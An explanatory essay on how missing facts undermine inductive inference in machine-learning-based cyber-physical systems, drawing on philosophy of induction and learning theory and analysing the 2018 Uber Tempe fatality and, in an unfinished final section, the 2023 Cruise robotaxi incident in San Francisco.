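# Missing facts and wrong decisions in machine-learning-based cyber-physical systems

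## What inductive inference is, and how a missing fact changes its conclusion

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include self-driving cars, automated insulin pumps and camera-steered aircraft, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) adds surgical robots and the smart grid. The software usually runs in a loop. In the loop that *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes for an automatic emergency brake, a sensing stage turns sensor signals into a list of nearby cars and cyclists with their positions, sizes and motion. A planning stage then chooses a manoeuvre, and an acting stage carries it out, overriding the driver if necessary.

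The sensing stage is now often a learned model, a rule that a computer has extracted from examples. Ratti's *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* discusses a small model that tells French bulldogs from Boston terriers by height and weight. Somebody measures dogs of known breed, an algorithm looks for the cut-off values that misclassify the fewest of them, and the resulting rule sorts unlabelled dogs. The rule can use only those two measurements, so it cannot take ear shape into account even if that would settle a doubtful case.

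Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Its conclusion can be false even when every premise is true. One common reason is a missing fact, meaning one that would change the decision if the system had it and used it. A missing fact in a spam filter can make someone miss an email, but in a car or an insulin pump people can get hurt, because the system acts physically on its conclusion.

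### How a new premise can overturn a conclusion

Suppose nothing beside a certain stretch of road can move, and a sign stands there. Then the sign will not enter the lane. This argument is deductive, so no further information can weaken the inference. Learning that a gale is blowing might give someone a reason to doubt that nothing there can move, but the conclusion would still follow from the premises.

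Ratti, borrowing a definition from the philosopher John Norton, calls an inference inductive when evidence supports a hypothesis without deductively establishing it. A new premise can therefore undermine the conclusion. Suppose that of 10,000 objects that cars have passed beside the lane, 9,980 stayed out of it. Another object beside the lane will then very probably stay out too. But if we learn that this object has been drifting sideways towards the lane for the last two seconds, a driver can no longer rely on that conclusion, even though the earlier premises are still true and nobody made a mistake in drawing it.

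In 1739, David Hume asked what justifies inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Such inferences presuppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a claim philosophers call the uniformity principle. Pure reasoning cannot prove the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already relies on it. Hume thought that habit, not reason, drives these inferences, but he did not conclude that people should stop making them.

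Hume's problem would remain even for a machine with perfect sensors and complete records, but missing facts cause a more ordinary failure. Even if drifting objects behave tomorrow exactly as they did yesterday, the inference about the object beside the lane still goes wrong, because whoever set up the record put drifting and stationary objects under one heading. As Ratti points out, today and tomorrow can resemble each other in indefinitely many respects, so assuming that nature is uniform does not settle which resemblances to rely on.

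Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, illustrates the choice of heading with an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. A card drawn from an ordinary pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Its back turns out to carry a mark, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. Each probability is correct relative to the information behind it, but nearly everyone would rather base a bet on the second.

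The philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned this preference into a rule, the requirement of total evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that a probability should guide a person's bets only if it is based on all the relevant evidence the person has. Some definitions of induction include this rule. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky adopt Gerhard Schurz's definition: if r% of the Fs observed so far have been Gs, then the next F will be a G with a probability of about r%, and one should predict a G provided that r is more than 50 and that being an F is the *total* evidence about the next individual. If a car's sensors have seen an object drifting, "it is beside the lane" is not the total evidence about that object, so the 99.8% does not apply to it.

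Carnap's rule only governs evidence that the reasoner has. A car that measures sideways movement and throws the measurement away before planning breaks the rule. A car that never measures it complies perfectly and can hit the object all the same. For a reason to go and get evidence one has to turn to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and which Torsell reviews. An agent must choose one act from several and may first make an observation that costs nothing. Write $f(j,k)$ for the contribution that act $j$ makes to expected utility in the cases where the observation has result $k$. Then

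$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it must pick one act for all results. Learning a fact first therefore never lowers expected utility, and it raises it unless the same act would be best whatever the observation showed.

The proof assumes that making the observation uses no time or other resources, and that the agent can list the hypotheses and possible results beforehand. Both assumptions often fail for machines in traffic. Watching an object for another half second leaves less distance for stopping, and nobody can calculate the value of an observation they haven't thought of.

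### What a test score guarantees

Before releasing a learned model, engineers measure its error on test cases that they kept out of its training. The theory behind this practice distinguishes two quantities. The true risk of a rule $h$ is its average loss over the whole population of cases it could meet. The empirical risk is its average loss over the $n$ cases on which somebody has tried it:

$$\hat R_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

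Here $x_i$ holds the recorded facts about case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and the loss $L$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far the empirical risk is likely to be from the true risk. If the test cases are independent draws from the population, and the engineers fixed the rule before looking at them, the probability that the two risks differ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound to 5% with $n = 10{,}000$ test cases gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$. If a model errs on 3% of those cases, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, within about 1.4 percentage points of 3%. Halving that margin requires four times as many test cases.

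This result is strong because it holds for both a two-line rule about dogs and a neural network with billions of parameters, and it can be applied without understanding the model. But it depends entirely on the assumption about where the test cases come from. Rueß and Burton remark that five hours on a stretch of highway in Alaska do less to approximate real-world driving than collecting scenarios at the Gate of India would. Ten thousand test cases from Alaska tightly bound the error there but don't bound the error in Mumbai, which is one reason test mileage alone proves less than it seems to.

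Varshney and Alemzadeh list further reasons why such guarantees do not ensure safety. The training cases may come from a different distribution than the cases in use, and engineers may be unable to find out how the two differ, which rules out the standard statistical corrections. Even when the distributions match, some kinds of cases are so rare that the training set contains none of them, and the model's behavior on those cases depends entirely on the assumptions its designers built into it. The theory also concerns average loss over many cases, but a given machine handles a limited number, so its actual loss can be well above the expected loss.

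The last and most important gap here is that Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the recorded facts $x_i$. Two test sets can have identical entries and identical errors even if only one of them has an unrecorded quantity that cleanly divides the cases into harmless and deadly ones. The inequality gives the same bound for both, so the bound can't show whether another variable would change a decision.

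### Does learning theory justify induction or presuppose it?

Philosophers disagree about how far such guarantees answer Hume. Ratti holds that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) is ordinary induction by enumeration and presupposes the uniformity of nature, just as Hume described. Spelda and Stritecky extend this argument by distinguishing two inferences. The model infers from its training data to new samples, while people infer that the places where they will use the model resemble the places where they tested it. The measured accuracy carries over only if the human inference is sound. They argue that learning theory cannot justify that inference because it assumes that all the samples come from the same source, and using the theory to support its own assumption would be circular.

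The no-free-lunch theorems are the technical counterpart of Hume's doubt. Roughly, they show that any fixed way of turning data into predictions does badly in some situations, so no method is good in general. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts this and still defends learning theory. It argues that most standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that people chose beforehand. Relative to that model, the theory's guarantees justify using the algorithm. This justification is local because it rests on the designers' reasons for choosing that particular model and doesn't require assuming that the world at large is suited to induction.

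Spelda and Stritecky use Schurz's work to look for a way to justify induction without any assumption about the world. Schurz's approach runs several prediction methods side by side, tracks their success, and predicts with an average that gives exponentially more weight to the more successful ones. After $n$ rounds with $m$ methods, the success rate of this combined forecast trails that of the best single method by at most $1.78\sqrt{\ln m / n}$, however the world behaves. For ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 2.7 percentage points. This guarantee is of limited use for a machine that can injure people, because it only compares the forecast with the best method in the pool. If all ten methods work from the same recorded facts, even the best one lacks the missing fact, and the score improves only through failures, some of which are collisions.

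The two sides disagree partly over whether a conditional guarantee can "justify" an inference. Both accept that the guarantee is conditional, and neither claims that it covers the choice of what to measure. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), formalising a learning problem already involves important modelling assumptions, including the choice of features (the recorded variables) and of the loss function, but discussions of a method's built-in assumptions usually take those choices as given. An example with small numbers shows how heavily a conclusion can depend on these choices.

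### An object beside the lane

In an invented example, a car company has a log of 10,000 encounters in which one of its cars approached an object beside the lane. In 20 of them, the object entered the lane. Needless braking does 1 unit of harm, from the jolt and the risk of being hit from behind, and a collision does 300. In this example, braking always prevents a collision, and not braking always leads to one if the object enters the lane.

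Without further information, not braking has an expected loss of 300 × 20/10,000 = 0.6 per encounter. Braking every time has an expected loss of almost exactly 1, so a planner that minimises expected loss does not brake.

Suppose that in 100 of the encounters the object had already moved sideways, and that 18 of the 20 entries are among those 100.

| Encounters | Number | Object enters the lane | Expected loss of not braking | Cheaper choice |
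|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 20 (0.2%) | 0.6 | do not brake |
| Object had moved sideways | 100 | 18 (18%) | 54 | brake |
| Object had not moved sideways | 9,900 | 2 (0.02%) | 0.06 | do not brake |

For an object that had moved sideways, the expected loss from not braking is more than fifty times the loss from braking. A planner with access to the movement brakes in those 100 encounters, 82 times needlessly, and still has the 2 collisions with objects that had not moved sideways. Its total loss is 82 + 600 = 682, or about 0.07 per encounter, down from 0.6. This reduction is consistent with Good's theorem, which states that a free observation lowers expected loss when it changes the choice.

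Other facts would change the probability but not the choice. Suppose 2,000 of the objects were red and 5 of those entered the lane, compared with 15 of the other 8,000. The expected loss of not braking is then 0.75 for red objects and 0.56 for the rest. Both are below 1, so the planner makes the same choice in either case, and knowing the colour does not reduce the expected loss. Colour is evidence, but its absence from the log is not a missing fact in the sense used here.

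Judged by the original log, the decision not to brake was fairly good. Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points is too wide to be useful for an event this rare, but an exact binomial interval puts the entry rate between 0.12% and 0.31% with 95% confidence, and even at 0.31% the expected loss of not braking is only 0.93. If the company logged a million encounters instead of ten thousand, the interval would narrow around 0.2% and the planner would still not brake, so more rows of the same data would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Adding a column that records whether the object had moved reverses the decision for 1 encounter in 100. The small log is large enough to support this reversal, because 18 entries in 100 encounters are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 27%, and even at 11% the expected loss of not braking is 33.

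Routine testing can fail to reveal that the column is needed. Suppose that the company scores its models by accuracy, the share of encounters in which the model correctly predicts whether the object will enter. Without the column, the most accurate prediction is always "stays out", which is right 99.8% of the time. Adding the column changes neither the prediction nor the accuracy, because 18% is less than half. The column therefore doesn't improve the model's score, even though the fact it records prevents nine collisions in ten. Varshney and Alemzadeh make a related criticism of standard practice, that the usual loss functions measure an abstract distance between predicted and true values, whereas safety depends on what an error does to a person.

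### Six ways a fact can be missing

In the example, the company never recorded the decisive variable. Machines can also lack a fact for other reasons, which require different repairs.

- No such case in training. Surgical robots learn from recordings of well-trained surgeons performing elementary gestures such as sutures, and Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that these recordings may not represent the variety of a real operation. Here more rows do help, if someone can collect the right ones.
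- Variable never recorded. The cases are in the data but the column is not, as with the sideways movement. Statisticians speak of a hidden variable. It takes a new sensor, or a person who knows what to write down, to supply it.
- Reading unavailable at the moment of decision. The model uses the variable and had it throughout training, but today the sun is in the camera. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a video image.
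- Possibility absent from the model's categories. Show a poodle to the rule for bulldogs and terriers and the output will be "bulldog" or "terrier". No measurement of the poodle, however precise, will produce a third answer.
- World changed since training. When Varshney and Alemzadeh's group at IBM built a model to predict which employees would resign, some of the useful predictors turned out to reflect contracts that bound staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company. Those contracts would run out and the pattern with them.
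- Fact sensed but discarded. Manhole covers produce spurious radar reflections, another of Rueß and Burton's examples, and engineers have good reason to filter out such signals. A filter that removes them can also remove the reflection of something solid. The repair in this case is a change to the software, and neither new data nor new sensors will do the job.

These can occur together in real accidents. Rueß and Burton describe a fatal crash of a car with its automated mode engaged, which they attribute to a very rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. White trucks and bright skies are each common, but the combination was scarce in anyone's data, and it also deprived the camera of the contrast it needed at that moment.

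### Chance, ignorance and unforeseen possibilities

Engineers have terms for what a machine lacks, but they fit the six cases only loosely. Rueß and Burton give the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability in an outcome due to inherently random effects, like the fall of a die. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, and more information can in principle reduce it. Rueß and Burton also use the term "ontological" uncertainty for what happens in an open environment that no one can specify completely. The specification is deficient when conditions arise that the designers did not know of or could not have known of, or when the environment drifts away from the one they had in mind.

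An absent category and a changed world are ontological in this sense, and the other four are epistemic. Where training lacked a kind of case, new examples reduce the uncertainty. Where a reading is unavailable, a second look may reduce it. Rueß and Burton imagine an emergency brake that, when another car's position is uncertain, directs more sensing at the car before acting. Where the software discarded a fact, the information is missing only from the planning stage, since the machine as a whole had it.

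A variable that nobody recorded is especially troublesome because its effect looks like chance in the data. In the original log of 10,000 encounters, the objects are alike in every recorded respect and 20 of them entered the lane, so an engineer could reasonably attribute the 0.2% to the randomness of traffic. Adding the missing variable to the log shows that most of this apparent randomness came from ignorance of that variable. The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on which facts are measured, and aleatoric uncertainty is best understood as the variation that remains once those facts are known.

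Methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty can fail to reveal that the column is missing. A popular one, which Rueß and Burton describe, trains several neural networks from different starting points and uses the spread of their predictions as the estimate. Twenty networks trained on the log without the column will all put the chance of entry near 0.2%, so the spread will be tiny. A reader who takes a small spread to mean that the system lacks nothing important will be wrong about the encounters that matter. Novelty detection, which tests whether an input differs from the training data, has the same weakness, because a drifting object looks like any other in the recorded columns.

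### Four kinds of safeguard

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety so that both chance and ignorance count. Where the possible harm is severe enough, a safe system is one that minimises risk, the expected cost of bad outcomes whose probabilities are known, together with the epistemic uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are not. Ordinary machine learning minimises only the risk. To deal with the rest they take over four kinds of safeguard from older branches of engineering:

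- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when builders fill an airship with something other than hydrogen, and for learned models it means rules that people can read and inputs with a causal connection to the outcome.
- Safety reserves leave a margin between expected and tolerable conditions, so that a model has to perform acceptably even if the cases in use differ somewhat from the training cases.
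- Safe fail means that the system remains safe when it cannot do its job, like a circuit with a fuse, and a model can achieve it by abstaining and passing the case to a person.
- Procedural safeguards lie outside the system's core function and include audits, training, warnings and the publication of data for others to inspect.

The IBM group noticed the expiring contracts, a problem of the kind discussed here, because it insisted on readable rules. But reading a rule reveals only the variables it contains, so a reader must know the subject to notice that one is missing.

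Reserves work even if nobody identifies the missing fact, but they add losses of their own, as the braking example shows. If the company distrusts its log and multiplies the measured entry rate by five, the expected loss of not braking rises to 3, and the car brakes for every object beside the road, so few people would ride in it. Braking every time prevents all 20 collisions, but the average loss is about 1 per encounter, compared with 0.6 for never braking and 0.07 with the extra column.

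Abstention depends on having someone to take over the case and enough time to hand it over. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept manual intervention for decisions on long enough time scales. For decisions within milliseconds, the only option they see is a device like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops operations "in a reasonable manner". Whether a stop is reasonable depends on where the machine is and who is next to it, and the machine may lack those facts too.

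## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose movement was discarded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built its own automated driving system into a Volvo XC90, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using the log of what the software computed about Herzberg as the car approached her. The log shows no sensor failure. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 350 feet (107 m) ahead. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would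 be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

### How the software turned a detection into a plan

The car carried a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to locate objects, calculate their speed and heading, and classify each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The class largely determined how the software predicted an object would move. The software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the "goal" of travelling along that lane, and it could assign a bicycle the same goal. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it, to generate possible paths. If one of these crossed the car's own path, the software changed the car's motion plan by slowing or steering.

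A goal in this sense is an inductive generalisation. Most vehicles in a lane do follow it, so the inference from "vehicle in the left lane" to "will continue along the left lane" is usually right. Three design rules restricted what else could enter the inference:

- When an object's label changed, the software dropped its tracking history and treated it as new.
- An object labelled "other" received no goal. The software assumed that it would stay where it was, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.
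- A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk received no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity, but only as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

The NTSB report gives no reason for dropping the history. The rule would make some sense if a new label usually meant that the sensors had found a different object. It did no harm when an object's label stayed the same, but Herzberg's label kept changing.

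### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The car was traveling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) in the right-hand of two through lanes, and she had to cross two turning lanes and the left through lane to reach its lane. The log records the following labels and predictions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | no |
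| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stays where it is | no |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is | no |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane | no |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above | no |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is | no |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | no |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is | partly |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's lane | fully |

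Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded the record of where she had been, and it treated any object without a record as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to begin, the software applied the lane-following goal and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. The new record covered only 0.3 seconds of walking at 3.9 seconds before impact, and only 0.1 seconds, in which a person moves less than the length of a shoe, at 2.5 seconds before impact.

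At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, so the software no longer disregarded her. It classified her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

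### What the prediction left out

The prediction lacked two facts. The designers had left out the possibility that people cross roads between crosswalks, and the software had thrown away sensor measurements showing that this object was moving sideways.

Most press coverage focused on the software's failure to allow for jaywalking. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* claimed that the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. This reading comes partly from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report that preceded the final one and that links the software's failure to label the victim a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk.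 According to the clearer analysis in the NTSB's final report, the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but would not give them the goal of crossing mid-block. Why it failed to identify this pedestrian remains unexplained, beyond the remark that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

The discarded movement mattered more in this crash than the omitted possibility, and this affects which repair would have helped. If Uber had only added a crossing goal for pedestrians, the goal would not have applied to Herzberg, because the software had not labelled her a pedestrian. If Uber had instead kept the tracking history through changes of label, the software would have had a continuous record of an object moving across the road, whatever its label. This would probably have been enough, but the lane-following goal also shaped the predictions, and the software assumed that "other"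 objects stood still.

The road widths in the NTSB report allow a rough estimate of Herzberg's speed and path (the author's estimate, not the Board's). At first detection she was about 10 feet from the median kerb, in the middle of the turning lanes, and 1.7 seconds later she had walked about 10 feet further and just entered the left through lane. That is about 1.8 m/s, a brisk walk. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot left lane in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the car arrived. In the log, she is first partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact. Extending a straight line through her positions would therefore have predicted the conflict well, and this doesn't require knowing whether the object is a person, a bicycle or a vehicle.

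Carnap's rule required the software to use the movement, because it was part of the total evidence about this object. A prediction based on it could still have been wrong, since pedestrians often stop between lanes to let a car pass.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross between crosswalks, but nobody had put this into the software. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to teach them to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. At the crash site, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and four signs telling people not to cross. Test driving did not correct the omission, although Uber's fleet had already covered this route about 50,000 times. Even if all of those runs had used the same software and none had struck a pedestrian, one could conclude with 95% confidence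 only that the rate of such crashes was below about 1 in 17,000 runs. The operators' interventions would also have hidden some of the failures.

### Was there room to stop?

The NTSB report does not work out a stopping distance for the automated system, but it contains the necessary figures. The following is the author's estimate. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² in each second. (Engineers call the rate of change of acceleration "jerk", so this is a jerk limit of 5 m/s³.) From 20 m/s, the brakes need 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. In that time the car travels

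$$d_1 = 20(1.4) - \tfrac{1}{6}(5)(1.4)^3 \approx 25.7\ \text{m}$$

and slows to $20 - \tfrac{1}{2}(5)(1.4)^2 = 15.1$ m/s. Full braking then takes it another

$$d_2 = \frac{15.1^2}{2(7)} \approx 16.3\ \text{m},$$

which makes 42 m in all.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m (243 feet) from the point where it hit her. If the software had correctly predicted her path then, the car could have stopped with 32 m to spare. Hard braking would not have been necessary, since a deceleration of about 3 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time. Based on the recorded speeds, the last moment when the car could still have stopped in time was roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, when the software labelled her a bicycle travelling up the left lane, the car was about 47 m away and could just have stopped. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 m away and could no longer have stopped within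 these limits.

The estimate assumes that the brakes respond immediately and as strongly as the software commands, so the real margin would have been somewhat smaller. But the car only needed to slow enough for Herzberg to walk clear of its lane, not stop completely.

### A second without braking

When the software detected an emergency, it deliberately held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. It had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required exceeding the braking or jerk limits above.

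Uber said the reason was false alarms. A system still in development will sometimes detect a hazard that does not exist, and braking hard in response is also dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking, so the figure doesn't show that suppression was needed, but the worry was reasonable. The Board accepted that a brief suppression could make technical sense in a developmental system, but it objected to combining it with another rule, which determined what happened afterwards.

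After the one-second suppression period, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car therefore responded most weakly to hazards that it recognised very late. In Tempe, suppression ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

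The author estimates that immediate braking at 1.2 seconds, within the limits then in force, would have reduced the impact speed only to the low thirties, because the jerk limit kept braking force from building up in time. With Uber's later limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have fallen to the low twenties. Suppression therefore made the outcome worse, but most of the chance to save her had gone by the time it began.

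Volvo's own emergency braking might still have helped. The XC90's built-in system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, in which its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. This is a favourable case, since Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives the result some support. In that test, an XC90 with the system on either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

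### Why the operator did not intervene

Uber's design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. Operators were supposed to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. On this trip the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards.

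An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The Board estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much better there than the dashboard video suggests. In the video, she seems to emerge from darkness about 2 seconds before the impact. In a police test, an officer in the car could make out a colleague standing with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

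The software gave the operator no help in those seconds. The NTSB states that the car did not alert her when suppression began, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it did. The alert sounded a second later, with 0.2 seconds left. When suppression began, the software left the response entirely to her, though even an attentive driver would have struggled to respond at that point.

Her inattention was also a foreseeable result of the job. The NTSB calls it automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. According to the research it reviews, people detect failures less reliably as failures become rarer, so improving the software can make the person supervising it worse at noticing its failures. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, attributed her behaviour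 to those trips. On his account, she too was reasoning inductively, expecting the next trip to be uneventful because the earlier ones had been.

Uber had weakened the checks on this inference. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, after a tablet had made it easier to record events. Beene and Levin mention that Cruise, another robotaxi company, was using two. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. Uber had reason to look, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

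### What the Board named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

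The NTSB did not name the software's wrong prediction as the probable cause. It reasoned that a system under development will fail, so the risk to the public depends on the layers of protection around it, and the operator was the last of those layers. This is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but it does not fully explain how the error arose, because an attentive operator would have prevented the death without making the prediction any better. The NTSB also leaves legal blame to the courts. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment under an agreement for three years of supervised probation, as WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond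 instantly in such a situation.

### Uber's changes and the simulated rerun

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed each of the rules involved:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them to predict its path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could receive the goal of crossing the road.
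- Action suppression was gone, and the car braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of the collision.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.

Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

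At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash. This fits the stopping-distance estimate, since 88 m is about twice the distance the car needed to stop.

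Uber conducted the rerun itself, and by then its engineers knew which case the software had to pass, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle situations they had not foreseen. The rerun also tested many changes at once, and according to the NTSB's factual report, the new version included changes besides those listed. Because the software now recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, the rerun cannot show whether retaining her movement would have been enough without the correct label.

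Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The old trade-off between false alarms and late braking could return at higher speeds. The lower speed also added a considerable safety margin. By the same calculation as before, the car needs about 16 m to stop from 25 mph even under the original limits, compared with 42 m from 45 mph. The shorter distance helps with any late prediction, whatever fact was missing from it.

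## Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian under the car

Unlike the software's error in Tempe, the one in San Francisco came after the collision. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then made her injuries worse because its software drew a false conclusion about the collision. The car belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, and nobody was in it. At about 9:29 pm, a human-driven Nissan struck the woman on a crosswalk near 5th and Market Streets and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped for an instant, and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath. She was severely injured. The Nissan's driver fled.

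Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports together, after blacking out parts of Exponent's analysis as confidential. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light. That caution applies more to Exponent's judgements about what was avoidable than to the times and speeds, which come from the car's recordings.

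### From the green light to the final stop

The two cars had waited side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

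| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The paths predicted for her and the Nissan imply a possible collision | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then picks her up only intermittently | about 17.6 mph |
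| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop | slowing |
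| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's had correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian. It had tracked her for more than half a minute and correctly predicted that she would clear the robotaxi's lane. It also predicted a path for the Nissan. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, but not whether the woman and the Nissan might collide. When they collided, it was still predicting that neither would enter the robotaxi's lane.

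That prediction was reasonable as long as both kept moving as they had been. But a collision would change how both moved, and the software's own predicted paths had implied one for 1.9 seconds. The missing fact was the possibility of this collision, which the planning stage did not represent, although the system had already computed everything needed to detect it.

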